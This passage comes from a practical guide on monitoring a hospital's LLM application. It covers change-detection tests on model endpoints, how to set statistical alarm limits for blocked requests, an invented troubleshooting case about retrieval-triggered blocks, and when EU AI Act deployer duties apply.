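The test can miss a change in the model if its prompts don't cover the affected subject. For example, a hospital whose test has no toxicology questions won't notice a new block on toxicology. The set should include harmless and borderline questions from every subject that matters to the hospital, with a smaller number of plainly harmful ones. The application must not answer test prompts from a cache of old replies, or the test will keep passing even if the model changes.

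To narrow down the cause further, the hospital can run each prompt twice, once through the full application and once directly through the provider's API. If only the application's result changes, the cause is probably in the hospital's own software, documents or settings.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built an automated version of this test. Their system sends a fixed set of prompts several times each and converts every response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt, it then compares the old responses with the new ones:

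E = 2 × d(old, new) − d(old, old) − d(new, new)

Here d is the average distance between two responses from the groups named. If the model hasn't changed, an old response is about as far from a new one as from another old one, so E is close to zero. The system adds up E over all the prompts, then shuffles the old and new responses together many times to see how often chance gives a total at least as large. Because it repeats the comparison every few hours, it combines the results with a method that accounts for repeated testing.

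The researchers tested the system by running it hourly on models they hosted themselves and changing one thing at a time. It needed one run to detect a switch to a different model family, a newer version, new serving software or a compressed copy of the same model, but 18 runs to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. A small change could therefore affect users for most of a day before the system detected it.

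It also found real changes on commercial services. In December 2025, it flagged a change in a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In November, the open model Kimi K2 had set off the alarm on almost every run when hosted by DeepInfra, but never when hosted by its developer, Moonshot. An alarm that sounds on almost every run is little use for finding a particular change, and Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that constant variation in a provider's hardware can make a change hard to distinguish from ordinary instability.

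This kind of alarm doesn't show whether the new behaviour is less safe, since a change in formatting could trigger it. To check that, the hospital needs its own safety prompts, with people or a judge model to grade the answers.

General change detection can be very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that sending their one-letter prompt every hour would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. But their method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter gateway returned them. Leshin and colleagues' method works without log probabilities but uses 800 short requests per run. Running it every four hours would take 4,800 requests a day, which could matter for a customer close to its rate limit.

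### When to raise an alarm

With 20,000 requests a day and a usual block rate of 1.2%, the hospital expects 240 blocks. If each request has the same independent chance of a block, the standard deviation, which measures the typical random variation, is:

√(20,000 × 0.012 × 0.988) ≈ 15.4

Three standard deviations above the average is about 286 blocks a day. The count would exceed that limit by chance about once every two years, so a day with 300 blocks is worth investigating. Three standard deviations below the average is about 194. A sudden fall may be more urgent than a rise, because a filter may have stopped running.

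Real requests aren't independent. One user may rephrase a blocked question ten times, and a faulty retry loop may send it hundreds of times. The hospital should therefore calculate the standard deviation from its own past daily counts. If it is 30, the upper limit is 330. Counting blocked conversations instead of blocked requests removes much of the extra variation.

**Weekly cycles.** An average of 20,000 requests a day could mean 24,000 on weekdays and 10,000 on weekend days. At the same 1.2% block rate, a normal weekday has 288 blocks, so a fixed limit of 286 would trigger an alert on about half of all weekdays. At weekends it would not trigger one until the block rate had more than doubled. Separate limits solve both problems, and the formula above gives about 339 blocks for a weekday and 153 for a weekend day. The weekend limit probably suits public holidays too.

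A daily limit catches sudden jumps in the block rate better than slow drift. If the rate rose from 1.2% to 1.3%, the daily count would exceed the limit of 286 only about one day in 20. Over a week of 140,000 requests, the expected count is 1,680 and the upper limit is about 1,802. The new rate would produce about 1,820 blocks, which would trigger the weekly alarm about two weeks in three. The hospital should also keep comparing current rates with a fixed reference period, because a baseline updated with recent data will gradually shift with the drift and hide it.

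If the hospital tracked ten categories on two applications, it would have 20 counts, and upper and lower limits at three standard deviations would produce a false alarm about every 19 days. Widening the limits to 3.8 standard deviations would bring that back to about one a year but would miss smaller real changes. It may be better to keep the narrow limits and investigate only if a count is still outside them the next day, except in severe categories.

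Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour, making more than 4,500 comparisons a day. Even if the variation had followed a bell curve, an upper limit of three standard deviations would have given about six false alarms daily. They instead set the limit at 12 standard deviations and also required the change to be of a minimum size.

The formula also works badly for rare events. If a category averages two blocks a day, a count of seven or more is above the limit, and this will happen by chance over three times as often as the rule suggests. For a category such as suicide methods, a person should read every block instead.

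### An overnight jump in blocks

On a Wednesday morning, the hospital's team sees 520 blocks for Tuesday, where it expected 288. Nobody has released new code. In this invented case, the application runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, and the team works through six checks:

1. **Is the rise real?** The team compares blocked requests with blocked conversations and users. A retry loop would show many blocks in few conversations, and a logging fault might label timeouts as blocks. Here the number of blocked conversations has nearly doubled too, so the rise is real.
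2. **Which layer and category?** The adjustable filters blocked their usual number. Almost all of the extra blocks have the stop reason "refusal" and the category `bio`, so they come from Anthropic's classifiers.
3. **Where are they?** The team splits the blocks by application, region, language and user. The public website looks normal. The extra blocks come from the ward tablets, and from many different nurses.
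4. **What did the scheduled test find?** The prompts that went straight to the API gave their usual results. Of 20 toxicology prompts that went through the ward application, 11 were blocked, compared with one the night before. The users are not the cause, and Anthropic's classifier probably isn't either.
5. **What differs between the two days' records?** The model, filter settings and system prompt match. The document collection doesn't. An automatic update had replaced the toxicology manual with a new edition, which includes a chapter on nerve agents.
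6. **Does reversing the change fix it?** The team resends some of the blocked questions with the old edition, and nearly all of them get answers.

Anthropic's classifiers also check retrieved passages, so the new chapter on nerve agents has been causing blocks on ordinary questions about poisoning. The team restores the old edition for the day. Later it can index the chapter separately, so that the search returns it only when a nurse asks about nerve agents. A dashboard that counted only errors would have missed these blocks, because Anthropic returns them as successful responses.

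The same checks can lead to other findings:

| Finding | Likely cause | Temporary fix | Contact the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user or program accounts for most of the blocks | Misuse, a stolen key or a retry loop | Suspend the user, replace the key or stop the loop | If a warning has arrived |
| Many users raise one new subject, and test results are steady | A news story, or a jailbreak that people are sharing | Add a prepared message with sources of help | Only for a jailbreak that works |
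| Test results changed, and so did a filter setting | A colleague's edit or a new company policy | Restore the recorded setting | No |
| Test results changed, and a different model answered | A moved alias, a reroute or more fallbacks | Call the old snapshot, or another model that has passed the tests | If the name was supposed to be fixed |
| Test results changed, and all the records match | A new provider safeguard or a serving fault | Use a tested fallback, region or platform | Yes, the same day |
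| Plainly harmless requests fail too | Suspended access or an outage | Stop retrying and move to the approved backup | Yes, at once |

Staff can edit filters in a web console, so filtering can change even when the code hasn't. Microsoft Foundry shows the guardrails of all deployments side by side, and staff can sort the list to find disabled filters. An edited policy can take 30 minutes to take effect, so the team should wait that long before judging whether a correction has worked.

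Loosening the filter is the quickest way to reduce the number of blocked messages, but it can be the worst choice. After a celebrity dies of an overdose, for example, questions about the drug may come from both curious people and people at risk. Someone should read a sample of the blocked messages before anyone changes a threshold. The team should also give every temporary fix an owner and an end date. Otherwise, a hospital that temporarily goes back to an old toxicology manual may still be using it a year later.

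When the team contacts the provider, it should send the two nights' test results and the request IDs. If the hospital has lost access, it should appeal without waiting for its own investigation to finish.

### What official guidance and the law require

NIST's report, which draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants, sorts monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The measures above cover parts of the first five. The report sets no requirements. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for how to monitor, and they list basic questions that remain open, including how often to do it and who is responsible. Without an official alarm limit or sample size, the hospital has to choose its own and write down the reasons.

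The European Union's AI Act does create legal duties, though only for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what it requires of deployers, the organisations that use such a system:

- They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- They must monitor the system according to its instructions for use.
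- If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.
- If they identify a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
- They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

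These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July:

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

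The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the first group, and medical devices as an example of the second. Annex III also includes systems for emergency patient triage, so a chatbot that decides which emergency patients to treat first would be covered, but one that only helps staff find passages in a manual may fall outside both groups. The hospital needs legal advice on its own case, particularly because an organisation that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name can count as the provider. Providers have heavier duties, including having a plan for monitoring the system in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan.

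Other high-risk systems in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amended article doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, so a hospital that relies on this exemption should find out before its next upgrade. The delay does not affect other duties. The law firm Cobalt points out that the Act's transparency rules, which include a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026.

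There is little good evidence on how many companies monitor their systems this way. Participants in NIST's workshops said that many organisations don't check for violations of their terms of service, but the example in the report concerns fine-tuned models that people use to generate child sexual abuse material. The participants were invited experts and members of a NIST consortium, and nobody surveyed companies at large, so we can't tell from their remarks how common the problem is.

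According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding. A hospital can check whether it has this problem by picking one blocked request from five months ago and asking the team to find its record, the filter settings that applied and the reviewer's name.
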